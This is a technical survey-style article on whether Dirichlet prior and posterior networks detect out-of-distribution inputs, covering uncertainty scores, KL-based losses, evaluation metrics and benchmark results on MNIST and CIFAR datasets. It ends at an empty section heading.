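# Do Dirichlet prior and posterior networks detect unfamiliar inputs without being trained on outliers?

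## What do Dirichlet networks predict, and how is their uncertainty tested?

A Dirichlet network is a neural network that classifies inputs and measures how unfamiliar each one is. An ordinary classifier turns an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, into one list of class probabilities. A Dirichlet network instead outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such lists, and the spread of that distribution measures unfamiliarity. Prior networks, the earliest type, are trained on examples of outliers to give uncertain predictions for them. Posterior networks are trained without outliers and estimate how densely the training data populate the region where a new input falls.

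A system that reads medical scans or steers a car will eventually receive an input unlike anything in its training set, and it should then decline to decide or ask a person for help. To do this, it needs a signal that separates in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from another source. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020), standard networks lack this signal and make uninformed decisions when they should abstain.

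### What class probabilities leave out

The last layer of an ordinary classifier, the softmax, converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, which are treated as class probabilities. A system can abstain when the largest probability is low, but *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) points out that networks often give some class a high probability even on data very different from the training data. A low probability is also hard to interpret, and this was the starting point for *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018). A digit classifier can give similar probabilities to several classes because the input is familiar but ambiguous, like a scrawl halfway between a 0 and a 6, or because it is unfamiliar, like a photograph of a shoe. The distinction matters because more labelled digits will not make the scrawl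 any clearer, whereas a system that keeps receiving photographs of shoes needs some in its training data.

Researchers call the scrawl's kind of uncertainty aleatoric (or data) uncertainty, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Malinin and Gales add a third term, distributional uncertainty, for when the test data come from a different source than the training data.

An older remedy is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. With three classes, every list of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in one class. If all the predictions land in the middle of the triangle, the networks agree that the input is ambiguous; if they scatter, the input is probably unfamiliar. This takes one pass per network, and the predictions don't always scatter when the input is unfamiliar. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey by Ulmer,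 Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), illustrates the problem with petal measurements from three species of iris. For a test point far from all three clusters of flowers, an ensemble of 50 networks still favoured two of the species, while a single Dirichlet network spread its distribution almost evenly over the triangle. One chosen point in a toy problem is weak evidence, but it illustrates the aim of a Dirichlet network, which is to predict the whole distribution of plausible probability lists in one pass.

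### The distribution and its two readings

For $C$ classes, a Dirichlet distribution has $C$ positive concentration parameters, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_C$, and assigns to each list of class probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_C)$ the density

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{c} \Gamma(\alpha_c)} \prod_{c=1}^{C} p_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \alpha_c ,$$

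where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The sum $\alpha_0$ is the precision. The mean of the distribution gives class $c$ the probability $\alpha_c / \alpha_0$, and the network uses that mean as its prediction. So the ratios between the parameters fix what the network predicts, and their total fixes how tightly the distribution clusters around that prediction.

The simplest way to interpret the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution is as counts. Suppose a three-sided die has an unknown bias. We start from the flat prior $\mathrm{Dir}(1,1,1)$, under which every possible bias is equally likely, and Bayesian inference adds 1 to the matching parameter after each roll. After 29 rolls of each face the distribution is $\mathrm{Dir}(30,30,30)$, and after 87 rolls that all show the first face it is $\mathrm{Dir}(88,1,1)$. A Dirichlet network's training data usually doesn't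 contain the exact input, so the network has nothing to count and predicts the counts instead. The amounts it adds to the flat prior are therefore called pseudo-counts, or evidence.

Dirichlet networks need more than the standard training loss, cross-entropy, to make their precision meaningful. If a network sets $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is its raw output for class $c$, then the mean of the Dirichlet is the ordinary softmax. Adding the same constant to every $z_c$ multiplies every concentration parameter by the same factor, which changes the precision but not the class probabilities. Cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so it leaves the precision undetermined, as Malinin and Gales note.

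### Scores of unfamiliarity

Researchers use several numbers to summarise a predicted Dirichlet. Maximum probability is the largest entry of the mean, and predictive entropy, $-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$ with $\bar p_c = \alpha_c/\alpha_0$, measures how flat the mean is. Both depend only on the mean, not on the precision $\alpha_0$. The precision can also serve as a score, with low values taken as a sign of unfamiliar inputs.

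Mutual information starts from predictive entropy and subtracts the average entropy of the probability lists that the Dirichlet generates:

$$I = -\sum_{c} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c \;-\; \Big[\psi(1+\alpha_0) - \sum_{c} \bar p_c\, \psi(1+\alpha_c)\Big],$$

where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The subtraction removes the ambiguity that every plausible list shares and leaves the disagreement between lists. Differential entropy measures the spread of the Dirichlet density directly. It reaches its maximum when the density is flat, and it can be negative.

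Four distributions over three classes show how the scores differ (entropies and mutual information are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit):

| Distribution | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1), unfamiliar | 0.33 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| Dir(30, 30, 30), ambiguous | 0.33 | 1.10 | 90 | 0.01 | −3.33 |
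| Dir(88, 1, 1), confident | 0.98 | 0.12 | 90 | 0.01 | −7.00 |
| Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), spiked | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0.84 | −13.02 |

Unlike maximum probability and predictive entropy, precision and mutual information can separate the unfamiliar case from the ambiguous one. They also score the ambiguous and confident cases almost alike, as a detector of unfamiliar inputs should. Differential entropy also ranks the unfamiliar case highest, but it distinguishes the ambiguous case from the confident one, so it partly measures ambiguity.

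The measures disagree on the last row, where the concentration parameters are below 1. The density then piles up at the corners and edges of the triangle, which amounts to being certain of some class without indicating which. Precision and mutual information indicate extreme unfamiliarity, while differential entropy indicates more certainty than for Dir(88, 1, 1). Charpentier and colleagues call such parameters degenerate. Nothing in a prior network prevents them, but the group's posterior network (PostNet) rules them out by adding its evidence to a prior of 1 per class.

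The choice of score matters more when classes overlap. Malinin and Gales trained a small prior network on three clusters of points in the plane. When the clusters were well separated, predictive entropy and differential entropy behaved identically, low on the data and high elsewhere. When the clusters overlapped, predictive entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, while differential entropy stayed low over the whole region of training data. Popular image benchmarks have cleanly separated classes, so the simpler scores often look just as good on them.

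### The members of the family

The methods differ in how they determine the precision. Some train the network on auxiliary outliers, which are OOD examples with a flat Dirichlet as the target. Others use a density term, a normalised model of where the training data lie in the network's internal representation. The rest rely on the loss function or on other networks.

| Method | What shapes the precision | Auxiliary outliers | Density term |
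|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | Sharp target on ID data, flat target on outliers | Yes | No |
| PostNet | One learned density per class | No | Yes |
| Natural posterior network (NatPN) | One learned density for all classes | No | Yes |
| Evidential deep learning | Squared error averaged over the Dirichlet, plus a pull towards the flat prior | No | No |
| Belief matching | Variational inference, which fits the Dirichlet to an approximate posterior | No | No |
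| Ensemble distillation | Likelihood of the predictions of an ensemble | No | No |

Kopetzki and colleagues classify four of these methods in the same way. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) later introduced NatPN, which extends the idea from classification to regression and the prediction of counts. The online overview *A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks* lists belief matching, which Joo and colleagues proposed in 2020, among the methods that train without OOD data. Ensemble distillation doesn't fit the "neither" group perfectly, because it first requires training an ensemble, whose disagreement the Dirichlet network is then trained to reproduce. Malinin and Gales coined "prior network" for the method that trains with outliers, but Ulmer and colleagues also use the term for evidential deep learning and ensemble distillation.

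### How to score a detector

To test OOD detection, researchers mix a held-out ID test set with images or measurements from another source, compute an unfamiliarity score for every input, and check how well the score separates the two sets. A deployed system would also need a threshold above which it abstains. The two usual metrics average over all thresholds, so they measure how well the score ranks inputs but don't show whether anyone could choose a good threshold in advance.

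AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input receives a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly drawn ID input. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%, regardless of the relative sizes of the two sets. A value under 50% means that ID inputs tend to receive higher unfamiliarity scores than OOD inputs.

Such values do occur. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, until the classes overlapped, and then measured how well each score separated the digits from characters of other scripts. With the noise, AUROC fell from 98.8% to 58.4% for an ordinary network's predictive entropy, but only from 100% to 99.8% for the prior network's differential entropy. AUROC for the prior network's mutual information dropped to 22.3%, even though that score is supposed to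 discount ambiguity. Concentration parameters below 1 on the noisy digits would produce this pattern, as the spiked row above suggests, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, treats one of the two sets as "positives". Recall is the share of positives that a given threshold catches, and precision (unrelated here to $\alpha_0$) is the share of caught inputs that are positives. AUC-PR averages this precision over all levels of recall. Perfect separation again gives 100%, but random scores give the share of positives in the mix, so the chance level differs from test to test.

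The lowest possible value differs too, and it is not zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived it from the worst possible ranking, in which every negative comes ahead of every positive. Let $p$ be the share of positives. By the time such a ranking has caught a fraction $r$ of the positives, it has already caught all the negatives, so its precision is $pr/(1-p+pr)$. No ranking can do worse at that recall. The area under this curve is

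$$\text{AUC-PR}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{p}.$$

The most common image test in this literature uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) as positives and the 26,032 test images of SVHN (house numbers) as negatives. A detector that ranks the images at random would be expected to score about 27.8%, the share of positives. The lowest possible score is 15.4%, which means the detector ranked every negative above every positive.

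If the house numbers are the positives instead, the AUC-PR from random guessing rises to 72.2% and the lowest possible AUC-PR rises to 50.8%. An AUC-PR of 60% is then worse than guessing, though it would be far better than guessing under the other convention. Papers differ on which class is positive. Malinin and Gales use OOD inputs, while Charpentier and colleagues use ID inputs in their PostNet experiments. Kopetzki and colleagues say they use OOD data, but their results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN include several entries of 15.4%, which are possible only if the CIFAR-10 images were the positives.

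The lowest possible AUC-PR also depends on the sizes of the test sets. The PostNet experiments use a re-split CIFAR-10 with 12,000 test images, which changes this minimum to 17.8% against SVHN. Boyd and colleagues suggest rescaling AUC-PR so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best 1, but the main papers on Dirichlet networks report the unscaled value.

### The recurring datasets

Most experiments draw on a short list of ID datasets and pair each with a few foreign ones:

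- MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its usual OOD partners are FashionMNIST (clothes), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Omniglot (characters from many alphabets).
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Besides SVHN, its partners include CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of other kinds of object), LSUN (indoor and outdoor scenes), TinyImageNet (everyday objects) and CelebA (faces).
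- Segment and Sensorless Drive are tables of numbers, which describe patches of outdoor images and electric currents in motors. Here researchers usually leave one or two classes out of training and use them as the OOD data.

Two further tests alter the inputs. Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. Out-of-domain tests, which the PostNet paper introduced, feed images with pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network trained on values between 0 and 1.

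Some foreign datasets are much harder to detect than others. Malinin and Gales scored inputs by the predictive entropy of an ordinary MNIST classifier and obtained an AUROC of 99.5% against greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, 98.9% against house numbers, and 92.9% against SEMEION, another collection of handwritten digits that differs from MNIST mainly in the margin around each digit. A network might well read the SEMEION digits correctly, but they still count as OOD because they come from a different dataset.

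## What do prior networks learn from the outliers they are shown?

Cross-entropy does not determine a prior network's precision, so the network needs a further training signal, which auxiliary outliers provide. The network learns to set its precision according to how much more an input resembles the training data than the outliers the developers happened to choose. This does not determine its precision on inputs that resemble neither.

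### A sharp target and a flat one

In 2018 Malinin and Gales trained their networks with a loss built on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For densities $a$ and $b$ it is $\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \int a \ln (a/b)$, which is zero when the two are identical. If $q_x$ is the Dirichlet that the network predicts for input $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha^{(y)}) \,\|\, q_x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1) \,\|\, q_x)\big].$$

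The first part pulls the prediction for a training input with label $y$ towards a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of that class. The second part pulls the prediction for an outlier towards the flat Dirichlet.

Developers choose the precision of the sharp target by hand, because the data don't determine it. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN and 100 for CIFAR-10. They also moved a little probability from the correct class to each of the others, because a target with all its probability on one class is close to an infinitely thin spike, which is hard to optimise towards. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 they kept cross-entropy as an extra loss term. A reviewer complained that they weighted the in-distribution and outlier parts of the loss equally without justification, and later versions have an adjustable weight on the outlier part.

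### The fault in the forward divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the 2018 loss uses the forward direction, with the target first. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) argued that this was a mistake and swapped the two distributions.

Forward KL causes problems when classes overlap. If some inputs are so noisy that three labels are equally likely, the network is trained on such inputs with all three labels, each with its own sharp target. Averaged over the labels, the forward loss equals (up to a constant) the divergence from a mixture of the targets, which has a peak in every corner of the triangle. Forward KL is very large wherever the target has mass and the prediction has almost none. A single Dirichlet therefore has to cover all three peaks, which it can only do by concentrating its mass near the corners.

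If a familiar but ambiguous input has the targets Dir(101, 1, 1), Dir(1, 101, 1) and Dir(1, 1, 101) in equal shares, the best single Dirichlet under forward KL is roughly Dir(0.22, 0.22, 0.22), with a precision of 0.66 and a mutual information of 0.66. The flat Dirichlet for outliers has a precision of 3 and a mutual information of 0.27. By both scores, the ambiguous input looks more unfamiliar than an outlier.

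This is a likely cause of the very low AUROC for a prior network's mutual information on noisy digits, because that network was trained with the forward loss and the noise made the digit classes overlap. Spiked distributions would also explain why differential entropy still worked on those digits.

Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence fixes this, because reverse KL averages the logarithms of the target densities rather than the densities themselves. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is the sum of the terms $(\alpha_c - 1)\ln p_c$ plus a normalizing constant. Averaging several of these logarithms therefore gives, up to a constant, the logarithm of another Dirichlet density, whose parameters are the averages of the originals. In the example, the effective target becomes Dir(34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which has one peak in the middle of the triangle and a precision of 103, the same as for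 an unambiguous input.

Malinin and Gales checked this on three overlapping two-dimensional clusters, with outliers in a thin shell around them. The network trained with the forward loss had higher mutual information along the class boundaries, within the training data, than outside the data. With the reverse loss, mutual information was low throughout the training data and high outside it.

The reverse loss also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the forward loss without auxiliary cross-entropy gave an error rate of 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for a standard network and 7.5% for the reverse loss. The paper reports no forward result for CIFAR-100, where the error rate was 28.1% with the reverse loss and 30.4% for the standard network. The gains in out-of-distribution detection were smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, AUROC rose from 97.8% to 98.2% against SVHN and from 92.4% to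 95.7% against TinyImageNet.

### Where the outliers come from

Both versions of the loss require outliers, but nobody can sample from every kind of input outside the training distribution. Random noise is the easiest substitute to generate. Charpentier and colleagues, for example, used images with uniformly random pixel values as the outliers when they trained a prior network for MNIST.

Generated images can lie closer to the data. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales fitted a factor analysis model, which produces images from 50 hidden random numbers. They increased the variance of those numbers so that the images fell at the edge of the region that digits occupy. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail a related but more elaborate method, EDL-GEN, which compresses a training image into a short code with an autoencoder,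 adds noise to the code and decodes the result. A small network learns how much noise to add, with the aim of making the noisy codes hard to tell from real codes but the decoded images easy to tell from real images.

For colour photographs, researchers mostly take the outliers from another dataset. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 as the outliers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 for SVHN, and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, also prefer real datasets, arguing that they are more practical and work better than artificial outliers.

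Wherever the outliers come from, choosing them means deciding what should count as unfamiliar. Another reviewer of the 2018 paper by Malinin and Gales pointed out that this depends on the application. For a speech recogniser, an unfamiliar input could be a foreign language, a word outside the vocabulary or an unknown kind of background noise, and detection performance can differ greatly between these.

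### Precision as a density ratio

How much the choice matters becomes clear from the output that minimises the loss. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, wrote the losses of several Dirichlet networks as a single objective. With reverse KL and a flat prior it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1} + v\, e_y))\big] + g\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}))\big].$$

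Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for class $y$ and zeros elsewhere, $v$ is the target evidence and $g$ is the weight on the outliers. A positive $g$ gives the loss of the prior network with reverse KL. Setting $g$ to zero gives the losses of belief matching, PostNet and NatPN, so the losses of these methods are closer to that of prior networks than their original derivations suggest.

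Imagine a network flexible enough to choose its output separately at every input, and unlimited training data. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the ID data and the outliers at $x$, and let $\eta(x)$ be the true class probabilities there. The input $x$ then contributes

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) \sum_{c} \eta_c(x)\, \mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1} + v\, e_c)) + g\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\, \mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}))$$

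to the loss. This is a weighted sum of reverse divergences to several targets. Dividing by the total weight, $p_{\text{in}}(x) + g\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$, does not move the minimum. The sharp target for class $c$ then has weight $r(x)\,\eta_c(x)$ and the flat target has weight $1 - r(x)$, where

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + g\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

As before, the best prediction is the Dirichlet whose parameters are the weighted averages of the targets' parameters:

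$$q_x = \mathrm{Dir}\big(\mathbf{1} + v\, r(x)\, \eta(x)\big), \qquad \alpha_0(x) = C + v\, r(x).$$

Shen and colleagues proved the case without outliers, where $r(x) = 1$ and the target is $\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1} + v\,\eta(x))$. Malinin and Gales had already noted in 2019 that the parameters change gradually across the border between data and outliers, at a rate that depends on the outlier weight.

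With ten classes, a target evidence of 100 and an outlier weight of 1, the formula gives these values for an input whose class is clear:

| ID density : outlier density | $r(x)$ | Precision | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.85 |
| 1 : 99 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.18 |

At a density ratio of 9:1, an input that is equally likely to belong to two classes would have two parameters of 46 and eight of 1, so its precision would again be 100. In the ideal case, then, precision depends on the density ratio and not on ambiguity between classes, which is what prior networks were designed to achieve.

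Changing the outlier weight $g$ changes the precision but not the ranking of inputs. Raising $g$ from 1 to 10, the value that Malinin and Gales used for SVHN, lowers the precision in the first row from 100 to 57. Anyone who had set a threshold for abstaining would have to move it, but the AUROC would stay the same because it depends only on the ranking. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking by density ratio is the best possible way to separate two known distributions, so an ideal prior network is an optimal detector of the outliers it trained on. Experiments would have to show whether it also detects other kinds of outliers.

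When $g$ is 1 and a coin toss decides whether an input $x$ is drawn from the training data or the outliers, $r(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the training data. A binary classifier trained to separate the two learns the same quantity. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that such a classifier detects OOD inputs well if it is trained jointly with an ordinary classifier. The paper also finds that the score used by Outlier Exposure, which trains an ordinary classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on outliers, combines $r(x)$ with the class probabilities. EDL-GEN, as Davies and colleagues explain, has a binary classifier for each class, whose raw output directly estimates the logarithm of the ratio of that class's density to the outliers' density. The Dirichlet is thus a convenient way to express the comparison between training data and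 outliers, but other detectors make the same comparison without it. Shen and colleagues draw a similar parallel with detectors based on energy scores.

The formula also makes it harder to interpret evidence as a count of observations. A count would grow with the training set, but the size of the training set does not appear in $C + v\,r(x)$. Shen and colleagues trained several Dirichlet networks on samples of different sizes and found that accuracy improved with more data, while the average mutual information on held-out ID inputs barely changed. When an input has a precision of 110, 100 of that comes from the value someone chose for $v$, not from 100 observations.

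### Inputs that resemble neither dataset

Each input's influence on the loss is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + g\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Where both densities are close to zero, the training sets contain no examples, and the network's predictions barely affect the loss. For example, training a network on digits, with random noise as the outliers, does not directly constrain the precision it outputs for a photograph of a shoe. That precision depends on how the learned function extends beyond the training data.

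Even unlimited data would not necessarily help, because the ratio of ID density to outlier density can be large where both are tiny. For example, the inputs could be single numbers, with ID data drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers from one with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. The point −10 is ten standard deviations from the ID mean, so it is unfamiliar by any reasonable standard. But it is sixteen standard deviations from the outlier mean, so the ID density there is about $e^{78}$ times the outlier density. With the settings of the table, the ideal network would give this point a precision of 110, the maximum.

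Outliers with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 remove the problem. They surround the data on both sides and outnumber it near −10, so the precision there falls to 10, the value for a flat Dirichlet. Surrounding the data is easy in one dimension, or in the plane with its thin shell. But a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and no realistic collection of images could enclose the training data in every direction.

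Prior networks usually set $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, which can make their behaviour far from the data worse. If a raw output $z_c$ rises steadily as an input moves away from the data, the precision grows exponentially. Charpentier and colleagues report that prior networks trained without suitable outliers became more confident far from the training data. Their main example is the MNIST network trained with uniform noise as outliers, whose last hidden layer they limited to two dimensions so that they could map its uncertainty. The map showed low uncertainty in large regions away from the digits. But uniform noise is a weak choice of outliers, and a point on the map may not correspond to any image that could occur, so the map shows that overconfidence can occur but not how often it does.

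### Can a finite set represent everything unfamiliar?

Charpentier and colleagues argue that no explicit dataset can characterise the OOD distribution, because it includes everything outside the training distribution and is therefore infinitely large. They call the attempt "hopeless". They add that developers often have no outliers to train on, since unusual inputs are by definition rarely observed. They also object that nothing limits the total evidence a prior network assigns across all possible inputs, which can be many times the number of training examples.

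The argument is right that no finite set of outliers includes every kind of unfamiliar input, and the loss gives no guarantee for the kinds left out. But a classifier trained on a few thousand photographs of dogs still recognises new dogs, because it learns features that the examples share. A defender of prior networks can reply that a sufficiently varied set of outliers would force the network to learn what is typical of the training data, since no shortcut would separate that data from all the outliers at once. The network would then react to new kinds of outlier as well.

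That reply assumes the network will generalise from the outliers it was shown, and the density ratio shows how this can fail. If all the outliers differ from the data in one obvious respect, such as the speckled texture of random noise, a network can reach a very low loss by detecting that texture alone. It would then treat a clean photograph of a shoe as familiar. Malinin and Gales conceded in 2019 that an unsuitable choice of outliers can limit detection on complex datasets and that the right choice needed more study. Settling the question would require changing the variety of the outliers while keeping the network and the loss fixed. The main papers on prior networks compare losses more carefully than they compare outlier sets.

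### Separating ambiguous inputs from outliers

Nandy and colleagues found that the reverse loss still brings ambiguous inputs closer than clear ones to the flat target for outliers. It gives both kinds of input the same total evidence, but spreads an ambiguous input's evidence among the classes, which makes the Dirichlet flatter. They compare two distributions with a precision of 102. The mutual information is 0.0008 for a confident prediction, Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98), and about twelve times as high, 0.0097, for an ambiguous one, Dir(34, 34, 34).

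Trained networks also depart from the ideal formula, in which ambiguity does not affect precision. Nandy and colleagues used low precision from a reverse-KL network to detect which CIFAR-10 test images it had misclassified, and obtained an AUROC of 88.7%. Some of the misclassified images may look more like the CIFAR-100 outliers than a typical CIFAR-10 image does, but a score that separates errors from correct predictions this well measures more than whether the input comes from the training distribution.

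Their remedy is to move the outliers further away. Instead of a flat Dirichlet, they want the network to predict a spiked one for outliers, with all parameters below 1. These are the parameters that Charpentier and colleagues call degenerate, here produced on purpose. Simply lowering the flat target in the reverse loss led to uncontrolled parameters, so they designed a new loss that treats the mean and the precision separately. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a training input with label $y$ contributes

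$$-\ln \bar p_y - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \sigma(z_c),$$

where $\bar p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. An outlier contributes the cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the prediction, minus the same sum with weight $\lambda_{\text{out}}$. A positive $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ pushes the raw outputs up on ID data, and a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ pushes them down on outliers. They aimed for values around 5 and −5, which correspond to concentration parameters of about 148 and 0.007. The function $\sigma$ levels off at both ends, so the regulariser cannot overwhelm the cross-entropy. When they used the precision itself as the regulariser, training broke down numerically.

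This loss still depends on the outliers through the same density ratio. Only the regulariser, not the cross-entropy, constrains the precision. With an outlier weight of $g$, as before, the regulariser's combined weight at $x$ is $\lambda_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + g\,\lambda_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$. When $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ is negative, this weight changes sign where $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ equals $g\,|\lambda_{\text{out}}|/\lambda_{\text{in}}$. The loss pushes precision up on one side of that border and down on the other, so precision changes more abruptly than under the reverse-KL loss, where it varies gradually. Where neither dataset has examples, this loss constrains the precision no better than the earlier losses did.

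Nandy and colleagues tested the loss with both signs of $\lambda_{\text{out}}$. These are the AUROC values for mutual information:

| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | OOD test data | Reverse KL | New loss, positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ | New loss, negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 97.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 83.8% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
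| TinyImageNet | 25,000 ImageNet images | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The negative sign gives the best result in every row, as they predicted. In the two rows with large gains, however, most of the improvement comes from replacing the KL loss and already appears with a positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$, which is not meant to produce spiked distributions. The spikes also make differential entropy unusable as a score of unfamiliarity. On the CIFAR-10 network with negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$, differential entropy gave an AUROC of 6.0% against TinyImageNet, because it ranked nearly all the outliers as more certain than the familiar images.

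## Do prior networks recognise outliers of a kind they were not shown?

Prior networks recognise some kinds of outlier they were not trained on, but miss others badly. They do well when the new inputs resemble the outliers used in training more than the familiar data. When the new inputs are closer to the familiar data, or resemble neither, a prior network can do worse than ordinary classifiers trained without outliers.

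### The original results

In 2018 Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, then tested it on three datasets that had played no part in training. AUROC was 98.5% on SVHN and 94.6% on both LSUN and TinyImageNet. These are some of their results, with predictive entropy as the score for the ordinary network and differential entropy for the prior network:

| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | OOD test data | Ordinary network | Prior network |
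|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factor analysis images | Omniglot | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Factor analysis images | SEMEION | 92.9% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held-out images | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, held-out images | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4% | 94.6% |
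| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 88.7% | 94.6% |

Several of these tests used outliers similar to those shown in training. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet both consist of small colour photographs of everyday objects, so TinyImageNet was a new dataset for the CIFAR-10 network but hardly a new kind of image. LSUN, which contains rooms and buildings, is somewhat less similar. The SVHN network had a similar advantage, because it trained with photographs as outliers and then had to tell house numbers from other photographs.

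SVHN's house numbers were less like the CIFAR-10 network's training outliers, since CIFAR-100 has no class of digits. The network's AUROC on SVHN was still 7.7 points higher than the ordinary network's, almost as large a gain as the 8.6 points on held-out CIFAR-100 images. The MNIST network's only training outliers were synthetic images from the edge of the region that digits occupy, yet it separated Omniglot characters from MNIST digits perfectly and did almost as well on SEMEION, the hardest of the MNIST tests. These results are the strongest evidence for prior networks, because neither network was trained on anything much like the test images.

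The reverse-KL loss kept these gains on SVHN and TinyImageNet, and Malinin and Gales also reported 95.7% on LSUN in 2019. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored lower on all three, with 89.5% on SVHN, 93.2% on LSUN and 90.3% on TinyImageNet.

### A failure on CIFAR-10

The same 2019 paper contains a clear failure. Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on CIFAR-100, this time with TinyImageNet as the outliers:

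| OOD test data | Ensemble, no outliers | Prior network, TinyImageNet as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 85.6% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 57.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the prior network was barely better than guessing and almost 19 points worse than the ensemble. Malinin and Gales blamed this on the classifier's limited accuracy and on the outliers, which they thought gave too little contrast.

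The density ratio sets an ideal network's precision, which may explain why the outliers could do harm. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny web images, so a CIFAR-10 photograph probably looks more like CIFAR-100 images than TinyImageNet ones. If so, the network should treat it as familiar.

The difference may have nothing to do with the objects in the pictures. TinyImageNet images are 64 pixels wide, and the experimenters had to shrink them to 32. If shrinking leaves traces, such as slightly different sharpness, a network can lower its loss by detecting those traces and ignoring the content. LSUN photographs are even larger and also need shrinking, which would be consistent with the perfect score. This is a guess, and testing it would require outliers processed in the same way as the training data.

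Nandy and colleagues swapped the two datasets, using CIFAR-10 as the training outliers and TinyImageNet as the test, and their reverse-KL network reached 83.8%. Its training on nearby outliers carried over reasonably well to more distant ones. The failure in the table occurred when a network was trained on distant outliers and tested on nearby ones. Two experiments by different groups can't establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with the MNIST result, where the outliers also lay close to the data.

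### The same digits with different outliers

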